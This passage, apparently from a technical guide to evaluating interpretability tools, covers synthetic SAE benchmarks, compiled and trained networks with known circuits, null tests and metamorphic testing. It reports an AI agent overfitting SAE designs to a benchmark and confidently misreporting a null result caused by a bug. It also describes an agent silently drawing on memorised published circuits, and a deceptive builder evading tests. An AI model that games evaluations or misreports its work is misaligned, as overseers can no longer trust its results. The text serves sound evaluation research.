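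*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how one of the benchmark's developers told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the scores and left it to run experiments. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the probes that had been given the answers. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The developer estimates that a dictionary of this size, trained with the usual objective, can be expected to reach about 0.87 at most.

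Claude's most original change, taken from a 2010 paper on sparse coding, added a step in which the SAE corrects its first choice of active latents. At the strength that worked best on the synthetic data, this step "seems to break on LLMs", and at lower strengths the developer could not distinguish an improvement from noise. He suspects that part of the gain came from fitting the design too closely to one synthetic model. In another round, a bug kept Claude's experiment from testing anything, yet Claude confidently reported that the idea did not work.

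An examiner should therefore keep some synthetic models away from the builder. These hidden models should differ from the benchmark in their random directions, their mix of common and rare features, and the shape of their trees, because a builder can tune an SAE to any of these. The developer planned such a suite. It would be cheap, since training an SAE on SynthSAEBench takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, whereas he estimates that properly testing a single design change on real language models can easily cost more than $1,000.

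### Whether real features are directions

The best evidence that the synthetic data resemble real activations is that SAEs behave similarly on both. On language models, too, Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs do poorly on it despite good reconstruction, and ordinary probes detect known concepts better than SAEs do. In both settings, letting more latents fire raises recall and lowers precision. This support is only moderate because the developers chose the synthetic benchmark's settings partly to produce realistic behaviour, and activations with some other structure might produce the same four patterns.

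Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue from their results that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the hypothesis that features are directions. The results show that SAEs have problems even when the hypothesis is true, but they can't show that it is true of language models, where SAEs may have those problems and others.

There is also evidence that some features are not single directions. The benchmark's developers themselves cite *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues. A network might, for example, represent the days of the week as points on a circle. No single direction would then be the feature "day of the week", and an SAE might split the circle into several latents that each cover part of it. Other researchers have proposed that features occupy curved surfaces, or regions with flat sides and corners. The developers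 hope to add such shapes to the benchmark, but say that scoring an SAE on curved features is difficult.

Real activations can also differ from the benchmark in ways unrelated to curvature. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compared SAEs with identical settings on different networks. Almost every latent was usable on the language model GPT-2, but on the protein structure model AlphaFold3, 72% were "dead", meaning that they never fired on any input.

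The cause was a large constant offset in AlphaFold3's activations. At the start of training, a latent whose direction points away from the offset receives a negative signal on every input, so it never fires and training can hardly correct it. The share of latents that die this way depends on γ, the size of the average activation divided by the size of the variation around it. Over 100,000 samples, the expected share is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to zero for γ = 1 and about 39% for γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3, where competition between the remaining latents kills many more.

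Simon and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic activations, where the number of dead latents rose as they increased the offset. They then found a rank correlation of 0.82 between γ and this kind of death across 454 combinations of real models and layers. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the average activation before training reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

In this case synthetic data predicted what happened in real networks, but only because the researchers had already noticed the offset and added it to the synthetic data. SynthSAEBench has an offset of length 10 in activations with an average length of 28, so an SAE could do well on it and still lose most of its dictionary on AlphaFold3. An examiner can measure the offset in the real activations and give the synthetic activations the same offset. The examiner can't do this for the number of true features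 or for how they are correlated and nested, because measuring those would require a feature finder that already works.

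## Networks with known mechanisms

Synthetic activations can show whether a tool finds the right features, but they contain no computation, so they can't test a circuit finder. Testing one requires a whole network whose algorithm is known in advance. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, so researchers have compiled programs directly into a network's weights, or trained networks under constraints that force them to follow a given algorithm. They have also replaced the network with functions that already have a correct description, and tested whether an AI agent can describe them.

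### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer alternates attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position separately. Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a small language with one type of instruction for each of these components.

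One example program calculates, at every position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each letter as an "x" or not, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. Work out which values each node can take.
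3. Translate each node into an MLP or an attention head.
4. Assign these components to layers, so that every value exists before another component needs it.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the activations, at right angles to all the others.
6. Write out the weights.

The resulting network has two attention layers and two MLP layers. The first MLP layer computes the marks, the second attention layer averages them, and the other two layers do nothing. A circuit finder that includes either idle layer in its answer is wrong.

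This answer key is as reliable as the compiler, and it doesn't matter much who wrote the program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs in a later benchmark. Even if one of them doesn't do what the researchers asked for, the compiled network still implements that program.

The drawback is that compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables overlap. A tool could do well on them just by finding the nonzero weights, which would be useless on a language model.

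### Training a network to follow a known circuit

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic test cases, made by training new networks to imitate known circuits. Of the 86 networks, 85 follow programs compiled with Tracr, and the last follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in the language model GPT-2.

Their method is called Strict Interchange Intervention Training (Strict IIT). The researchers first assign each part of the program to a component of the new network and leave some components unassigned. Each training step then uses two inputs and adjusts the weights three times. For the program that counts "x", suppose the inputs are "xacx" and "aaxc":

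1. Run the program on "xacx", but replace its marks with those from "aaxc", which are 0, 0, 1, 0. The program now answers 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. Make the same swap in the network, by running it on "xacx" while the component assigned to the marks takes its activations from "aaxc". Adjust the weights to bring the network's answer closer to the program's.
2. Pick an unassigned component and swap in its activations from "aaxc". This should change nothing, so adjust the weights to bring the answer closer to the correct one for "xacx".
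3. Run the network on "xacx" without any swap, and again adjust the weights towards the correct answer.

The second adjustment makes the method strict. Gupta and colleagues found that under an earlier version of the training, which left it out, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. With Strict IIT, they continued training until swaps inside the circuit always had the predicted effect on held-out inputs and swaps outside it never changed the answer.

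Even so, the circuit is known only for tests that swap activations. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead, some components outside the circuit mattered. In one network, zeroing a typical outside component changed about 75% of the answers. They concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many in the field consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

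### Functions with known descriptions

Testing a tool that describes things in words requires correct descriptions for comparison, which SynthSAEBench lacks. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. An AI agent that can't see a function's code chooses inputs, observes the outputs and writes a description. For example, one function returns the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". An agent that tries only Japan, Kenya and France will miss the exception.

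Another function scores words by how closely they relate to road transport. An agent based on GPT-4 first tested six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. It then tested other vehicles and got 0.98 for "bus", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and nearly zero for "boat". It concluded that the function responds to "ground transportation vehicles", which is slightly too broad.

If the agent describes a function in code, the examiner can run the code and compare its outputs with the function's. If the description is in words, a second language model reads it and picks which of three examples fits it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The trusted base includes this second model and a third, which imperfectly imitates the functions that deal with meanings and facts.

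The best agent tested on FIND in 2023 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the figure is out of date. The agents often got a function's general rule right but missed a small region where the function behaved differently. This kind of mistake is still worth testing for, because a deceptive builder would have reason to leave out such an exception. FIND tests only what an agent can learn from inputs and outputs, so it can't show whether a tool reads a network's internals correctly.

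### Counting true and false positives

When a network's circuit is known, the examiner can check a circuit finder's answer against it. Suppose a network has ten connections between components, and the known circuit uses three of them, A, B and C. The tool scores every connection and ranks them A, P, B, Q, C, then the other five.

If the examiner keeps the top four, A and B are true positives, P and Q are false positives, and the tool misses C. Precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3. The false positive rate is 2/7, because seven connections are outside the circuit and the tool wrongly includes two of them.

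These numbers depend on the decision to keep four connections. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no such cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. This example has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. A ranks above all seven connections outside the circuit, B above six and C above five, so the AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

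### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, put circuit finders through both kinds of test, on one network with a known circuit and on four ordinary language models. For the known circuit they used AUROC. On ordinary models there is no answer key, so they measured faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly a network prefers the correct answer to a particular wrong one. N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything outside it replaced by values from a different input, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If the full network scores 5, the circuit 4 and the empty circuit 1, then f = 3/4.

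Two scores summarize f across circuits of many sizes. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f. Higher is better, and a tool scores higher when it finds components that help with the task.

One of the tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), appears in most of this research. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to" with "Ann". The table gives scores from MIB and from a follow-up competition reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

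| Method | AUROC, known IOI circuit | CMD, GPT-2, IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5, IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Hybrid ensemble (competition) | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
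| Stable-edge selection (competition) | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Exact edge patching replaces the value on one connection at a time and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by taking several smaller steps. Information flow routes uses no interventions and measures the similarity between what one component writes and what the next one reads. The first of the two competition entries averages the scores of four methods, and the second discards connections whose effect is sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

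Exact edge patching is nearly perfect on GPT-2 by CMD but worse than random on the known circuit. Information flow routes does reasonably well on the known circuit and poorly everywhere else. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it was slow and they ran it on fewer examples, and because measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The comparison includes only one constructed network, so it is weak evidence about any particular method, but it does show that an examiner shouldn't assume the two kinds of score agree.

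The competition improved scores on ordinary models. On GPT-2, for example, the best CPR rose from 2.30 to 2.43. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric. Their results include no scores on the known circuit for any entry, so the progress they report is in faithfulness.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness picks out the better circuit, using ten InterpBench networks and four tasks with published circuits in ordinary models. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They used a common measure of faithfulness, how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts, except on one task, where they counted valid answers instead. They called a pair "misranked" if the more faithful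 circuit did worse on the new prompts.

Faithfulness scores that replace values outside a circuit with values from other prompts misranked some of the circuits found by four automated tools. They misranked 8.7% of pairs on the constructed networks and 18.0% on the ordinary ones. Using zeros as the replacement values raised these rates to 28.9% and 41.2%.

Many of these errors are small. In a related experiment with circuits that the researchers had edited, choosing the wrong circuit typically lowered agreement by one percentage point or less when the replacement values came from other prompts. When the replacement values were zeros, agreement typically fell by about 14 points, which is a good reason not to use zeros.

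Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the replaced values, which also feed into the circuit and make it run under unusual conditions. Restoring some of the original values corrected 96 of 100 selected cases. But the search could try up to 50 restorations per case, which makes a high success rate less impressive.

Their results also show that a circuit can match the model's answers without capturing its mechanism. On nine of the ten InterpBench networks, circuits from EAP-IG agreed with the model more often on average than the known circuit of the same size did, and on the tenth they tied. Part of the reason may be that the researchers' version of each known circuit keeps every outgoing connection of its components, useful or not. But an examiner who had only the behavioural score would have preferred the wrong circuit to the right one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for comparing circuit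 finders, reports behavioural recovery and overlap with a reference circuit separately because a circuit can score well on one and poorly on the other.

### Published circuits as the answer key

Researchers often test a tool on an ordinary model by comparing the tool's output with a circuit that human experts have published. *MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to find circuits, measures the share of the published components that an agent recovers and calls this "ground-truth recovery". That term overstates how certain the published circuits are, because nobody built them into the model and the experts may have made mistakes in identifying them.

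*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour they are meant to explain. Geng and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit matched the model's answer on 99% of test prompts, while a published circuit for completing Python documentation did so on only 34%.

An answer key can also omit components that matter. Gupta and colleagues found that swapping the activations of GPT-2's first MLP changed the model's answer on the IOI task 99.9% of the time. The usual answer key leaves out this MLP because the researchers who found the circuit hadn't studied it. Scoring against that key therefore counts a correct report of the MLP as a false positive.

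In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of test in detail. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments on the model and revised its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls per component. A second language model, GPT-5, then compared the agent's explanations with those of the human experts.

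The agent seemed competitive with the experts, although it rarely matched them perfectly. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single step, did about as well. The comparison scores only the final explanation, so the agent got no credit for testing its hypotheses on new prompts.

Some of the disagreements were probably due to mistakes by the experts. Earlier work had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

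The agreements were also suspect, because Claude's training data may have included the papers. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the components by layer and head number and explained what each did. For another task, which involves tracking which object is in which box, Claude guessed an algorithm similar to the published one. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall the IOI circuit.

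This contamination was hard to notice. During its analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still got some components wrong. An examiner who read only the agent's reports would probably have taken them for original research.

Haklay and colleagues mixed the real experimental results with shuffled ones to separate the agent's reasoning from its memory. Accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. With fewer shuffled results, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern or because it used memory to compensate for the shuffled results. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

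### Scoring by interchangeability

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative score that needs no expert explanation. Interpretability tools often sort attention heads into groups that supposedly do the same job. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output.

The researchers exchange the weights that determine where a head looks and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on. They measure how much each exchange changes the model's predictions, and the average of the two is the "distance" between the heads. They then calculate a silhouette score for each head:

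s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head fits better in another group.

Across five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, so they were better than random but usually worse than the experts'. Groupings that agreed with the experts' also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.74 for the IOI task on GPT-2 but only 0.03 for the same task on Pythia-160M.

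The score is useful for choosing between several runs of a tool when no expert has studied the model. It doesn't measure whether the descriptions are right, because a tool could group the heads correctly and mislabel every group. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also seem interchangeable, even if they do different things. And an agent that remembers the published groups will score well without doing any analysis. So Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept that doesn't solve every problem they found.

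### From constructed networks to ordinary ones

There is some evidence that InterpBench networks behave like ordinary trained ones. Their weights have a similar distribution. When Gupta and colleagues removed the components that a circuit finder had rejected, the changes in accuracy were also closer to those in ordinary networks than the changes in compiled networks were.

But these ordinary networks were equally small and did the same simple tasks. Each InterpBench network runs a single algorithm and has too few features to need superposition, while a language model does thousands of things with the same components. Strict IIT also makes everything outside the circuit irrelevant. Ordinary training doesn't do this, and several different explanations may fit an ordinary network equally well.

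As with SynthSAEBench, a tool that fails on InterpBench probably won't work on large models, but there may be exceptions. Plain EAP did badly on the InterpBench networks, and Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because the long training made the gradients very small. A tool that relies on gradients could fail for this reason and still work on a language model.

Passing a test on constructed models is weaker evidence of how a tool will do on real models than failing one. Geng and colleagues measured a misranking rate about twice as high on ordinary models as on constructed ones, though the tasks and circuits also differed. An examiner should expect a tool to do worse on a real model than on InterpBench, but no one has a reliable estimate of how much worse.

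A clear advantage of constructed networks over published circuits is that the examiner can make new ones and, as with synthetic data, hide them from the builder. The InterpBench networks and their answer keys are public, but training a new network usually takes only one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

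## Tests on networks where there is nothing to find

A circuit finder that does well on networks with known circuits might also report circuits where none exist. To find out, the examiner can run the tool on a network that has learned nothing, such as one with random weights. Scientists call this a negative control. If the feature lister still prints "legal language", "obligations" and "sums of money" for a random network, the same list for the trained network is no evidence of what that network learned.

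*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a negative control in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans in the usual way. They found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. A scan contains so many spots that some will seem to respond by chance, and the usual analysis did not correct for this.

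The paper repeats the demonstration on a version of the language model BERT with random weights. A simple probe could still predict, with some success, whether a sentence from a film review was positive. An examiner should therefore compare a probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on a random network, as well as with guessing.

### Choosing what to randomise

A case with nothing to find is called a null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds, which answer different questions:

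- Random weights throughout the network: are the architecture and the input text enough to produce the result?
- Random weights in one block of layers: does the result depend on what that block learned?
- Shuffled labels: does the result depend on the real relation between inputs and answers?
- A random rotation of the activations: does the result depend on the particular directions the network uses?
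- A half-trained copy: does the result appear before the network has learned the task?

### Comparing the real score with the null scores

Suppose the tool's output has a score, such as the share of latents with a convincing label. The examiner runs the tool on B nulls and counts the number b that score at least as high as the real network. The permutation p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

If none of 99 nulls reaches the real score, p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 99) = 0.01. If three do, p = 0.04.

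The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the real run counts as one of the runs. If training made no difference to the score, each of the 100 runs would be equally likely to come first, so the real one would do so one time in 100. Without the added 1, the p-value would be 0/99. Belinda Phipson and Gordon Smyth explain in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) why no such test can justify a p-value of zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which the formula is exact. The examiner has to treat the real and null runs alike. If the builder spent a week tuning the tool on the trained network and no time on the random ones, the p-value will be too small.

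Twenty nulls are enough to get below 0.05, but a tool that makes many claims needs more. If it reports 1,000 features and the examiner tests each at the 0.01 level, about ten will pass by chance, as happened with the salmon. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 1,000, and reaching that level takes 19,999 nulls. Comparing the best feature in the real run with the best one in each null run needs fewer nulls.

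### Saliency maps on random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran tests of this kind on attribution tools for image classifiers. Such a tool produces a picture called a saliency map. They replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels. These classifiers could only memorise the answers, so a map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for them than for classifiers trained on the correct labels.

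Two of the tools, Gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. The maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a classifier.

Another tool, Integrated Gradients, produced a map that still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomized, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. Someone who only looked at the map could easily have accepted it.

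### Features in untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for SAEs. They trained SAEs on several Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They used a form of autointerp to score the labels of 100 latents from each SAE. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped on the largest model and were further apart on the smallest.

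A random network still passes on structure from its input, so not all the latents from random networks are false positives. Suppose the input is a sum of features, x = Dz, where z lists the features' strengths and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a matrix W of random weights gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same features at the same strengths but in different directions. If a latent fires on the word "rent" in a random network, the tool has correctly detected information in the network's activations, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network learned it.

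Heap and colleagues also ran a control that removed the structure from the input. They used the trained network but replaced each word's vector with new random numbers every time the word occurred. The label scores fell nearly to chance, so they can be used to detect the absence of structure, but not to determine whether structure came from training or from the text.

A different measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In random networks, a typical latent fired on one word or a few in every layer. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues consider this measure preliminary and do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

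### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An examiner can also leave the network alone and randomise part of the tool. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with SAEs after testing four designs on synthetic data.

The synthetic activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 true features, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, learned directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. But TopK, which activates a fixed number of latents on every sample, recovered 99.9% of the features.

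In a more realistic setting, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, and across the two settings the three weaker designs explained between 67% and 73%. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK therefore found about five times as many features as the others, but could not be distinguished from them by explained variance.

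This test is hard because a feature overlaps with its nearest neighbour about two and a half times as much as in SynthSAEBench, according to the rough formula for overlap between random directions. But TopK's success in the first setting shows that an SAE could recover the features.

The researchers then turned to real activations, mainly from layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

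- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random. Training can adjust only the threshold for firing and the decoder.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents. Sparse probing here uses the single best latent for each concept, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing is the RAVEL test.

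| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 on autointerp, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on SAEs.

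The conclusion about the scores seems right, but the restricted versions are less random than they sound. A soft-frozen direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can move far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, and Chanin's shuffling experiment showed that label scores and sparse probing depend only on the encoder, so the frozen encoder is the fairest null for sparse probing. Its score is a little over 60% of the way from guessing to the fully trained score, so training helps, but much less than you would think from 0.72 alone.

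The researchers also tested the differences statistically, in 30 comparisons across two SAE designs and three model layers. The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. With only three training runs per version, the other comparisons could easily have missed real differences. More runs would be slow, because each SAE took about 12 hours to train. Training 99 nulls would occupy one graphics processor for seven weeks.

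One of the most informative nulls was a failed training run, an SAE with a frozen decoder on the language model Llama-3-8B. It explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at sparse probing, but it still scored 0.49 for causal editing. The fully trained version scored 0.53, which might look like a moderate success without the null for comparison. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5.

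Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three restricted versions on the same data with the same settings, and report the gap for each score separately. An examiner can require a builder to do this, or preferably train the restricted versions without the builder's help.

### Circuits that the model did not use

Some circuit finders prune a network by switching off parts until only those needed for a task remain. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained language models with mostly zero weights and pruned them to small circuits that people could read. A researcher who repeated the work also got small, readable circuits, but found evidence that the original models worked differently from the circuits.

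One null test used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Rita went out," the circuit had to continue with "when" if the name was a woman's and "is" if it was a man's. No model would learn this from ordinary text, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes (single values in the activations) that did it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes, but a circuit of 30 is still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

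The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. One of the original models chose the pronoun using an attention head that attended to the earlier name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, but the circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. The pruned circuit had therefore left out an important part of what the original model did.

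Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second person and choosing the other pronoun. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and many of the resulting circuits got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong.

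Pruning can go wrong like this because it searches a huge number of possible circuits for one that does the task, and switching off some nodes changes what the others compute. These experiments used small models and replaced the removed values with zeros, a method Geng and colleagues also found unreliable. Circuit finders that don't optimise directly for success on the task may be less prone to the problem, but an examiner can test any of them on a nonsense task.

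### What a null test cannot show

A tool can pass a null test and still misdescribe a trained network, because the test only checks that the tool's output depends on what the network learned. The feature lister that reads layer 11 instead of layer 12 would pass, because randomising the weights changes both layers. A lister that swaps the labels "obligations" and "sums of money" would also pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing a null test "a low bar" for another reason: several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. Suppose two components can each produce the right answer without the other, and one tool reports the first while another reports the second. Neither tool finds anything in a random network, and both circuits match the model's answers, so neither a null test nor a test of the answers can distinguish between them. Preferring the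 smaller circuit doesn't help if they are the same size. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits and using more targeted interventions to narrow them down. Formal hypothesis tests for circuits can also set a higher standard than beating a random circuit.

Null tests are also weak against a deceptive builder. A language model with random weights can't predict the next word, so a tool could easily recognise it and print an empty list. A network with only one random block is harder to recognise, but if the original model is public, the tool could compare the weights and find the change.

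## Metamorphic testing when no correct answer is known

Planted faults, synthetic data and constructed networks all require the examiner to know the correct answer in advance. The team with the rental contract doesn't know the correct answer for its real model and text. It can still use metamorphic testing, which involves running the tool on two related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be. The examiner doesn't need to know whether either output is correct.

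### How the procedure runs

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, noticed that testers usually do nothing more with a test once a program has passed it. They proposed using passed tests to make new ones. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network of roads. In a large network, nobody can easily tell whether the path it returns really is the shortest. But if every road is equally long in both directions, the distance from c to a must equal the distance from a to c. The test has five steps:

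1. Run the program on a source input, such as the journey from c to a.
2. Apply a transformation, which here swaps the start and the destination.
3. Run the program on the resulting follow-up input, the journey from a to c.
4. Compare the two outputs with the expected relation, which here requires equal distances.
5. If they differ, report a violation.

The rule in step 4 is a metamorphic relation. If the relation is true, a violation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. On a map with one-way streets, the two distances can differ, so the same test would flag a correct program as wrong.

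The faulty program in the report updates its distances without checking whether it already has a shorter route. It gives 34 as the distance from c to a, by way of d and b. Swapping the endpoints exposes the mistake. So does splitting the route at b, because the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a should add up to 34.

A follow-up input can also target a particular kind of mistake. In another example, a program searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, but skips one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half. When it searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly returns position 6. Chen and colleagues then use it to search for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 at position 5 and 40 at position 7, and it finds neither.

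### Formulas with a known relation

Solvers suit this method because the examiner can prove that a relation holds. SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers take a formula about numbers, text strings or other data and return "satisfiable" if some values make it true and "unsatisfiable" if none do.

The formula "x > 0 and x > 1" is satisfied by x = 2, and "y < 0 and y < 1" is satisfied by y = −1. Since the formulas have no variable in common, the two values together satisfy both. The same argument works for any two satisfiable formulas without shared variables. It fails if they share one, because "x > 0" and "x < 0" are each satisfiable but can't both be true.

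A solver may find this combined formula no harder than its two halves. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, make it harder by tying the halves together. They introduce a new variable, z = x + y, which means that x = z − y and y = z − x. They then replace some occurrences of x and y with these expressions:

(x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1) ∧ (z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1)

The old values still work, with z = 2 + (−1) = 1, so the new formula must be satisfiable. A solver that returns "unsatisfiable" has a soundness bug.

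Fusing two unsatisfiable formulas needs more care, because replacing a variable can make a formula satisfiable. Nothing satisfies "x > 0 and x < 0", but replacing the second x with z − y gives "x > 0 and z − y < 0", which x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0 satisfy. The researchers therefore add the condition z = x + y, which rules these values out. They also join the two formulas with "or" instead of "and", so that the solver has to refute both.

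In four months, this method found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two widely used solvers, and 29 of them were soundness bugs. Some had been in released versions for years. *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) gives a later total of 62 confirmed bugs. The method depends on the fusion step. When the original formulas behind 50 of the reported bugs were joined only with "and" or "or", just five of the bugs reappeared.

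The examiner still has to know whether the original formulas are satisfiable. Winterer and colleagues sorted about 75,000 of them with Z3 and cross-checked the labels with CVC4, the same two solvers they were testing. If both solvers mislabelled a formula, a correct answer could later be reported as a bug. The risk is smaller with a new solver from an untrusted builder, because the examiner can get the labels from older solvers. Such builders already exist; *LLM2SMT* (2026) is about building an SMT solver with no human-written code.

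An alternative is to run several solvers on the same formula and compare their answers. This method found most of the 1,825 bugs that Winterer's group reported in Z3 and CVC4 (later cvc5) over five years. The *Fusion* documentation for yinyang, the group's software, recommends comparison whenever several suitable solvers are available. But semantic fusion needs only one solver, and it can catch mistakes that solvers share. In one case, Z3 and CVC4 both reported that the same unsatisfiable formula was satisfiable, so comparing their answers would have missed the error.

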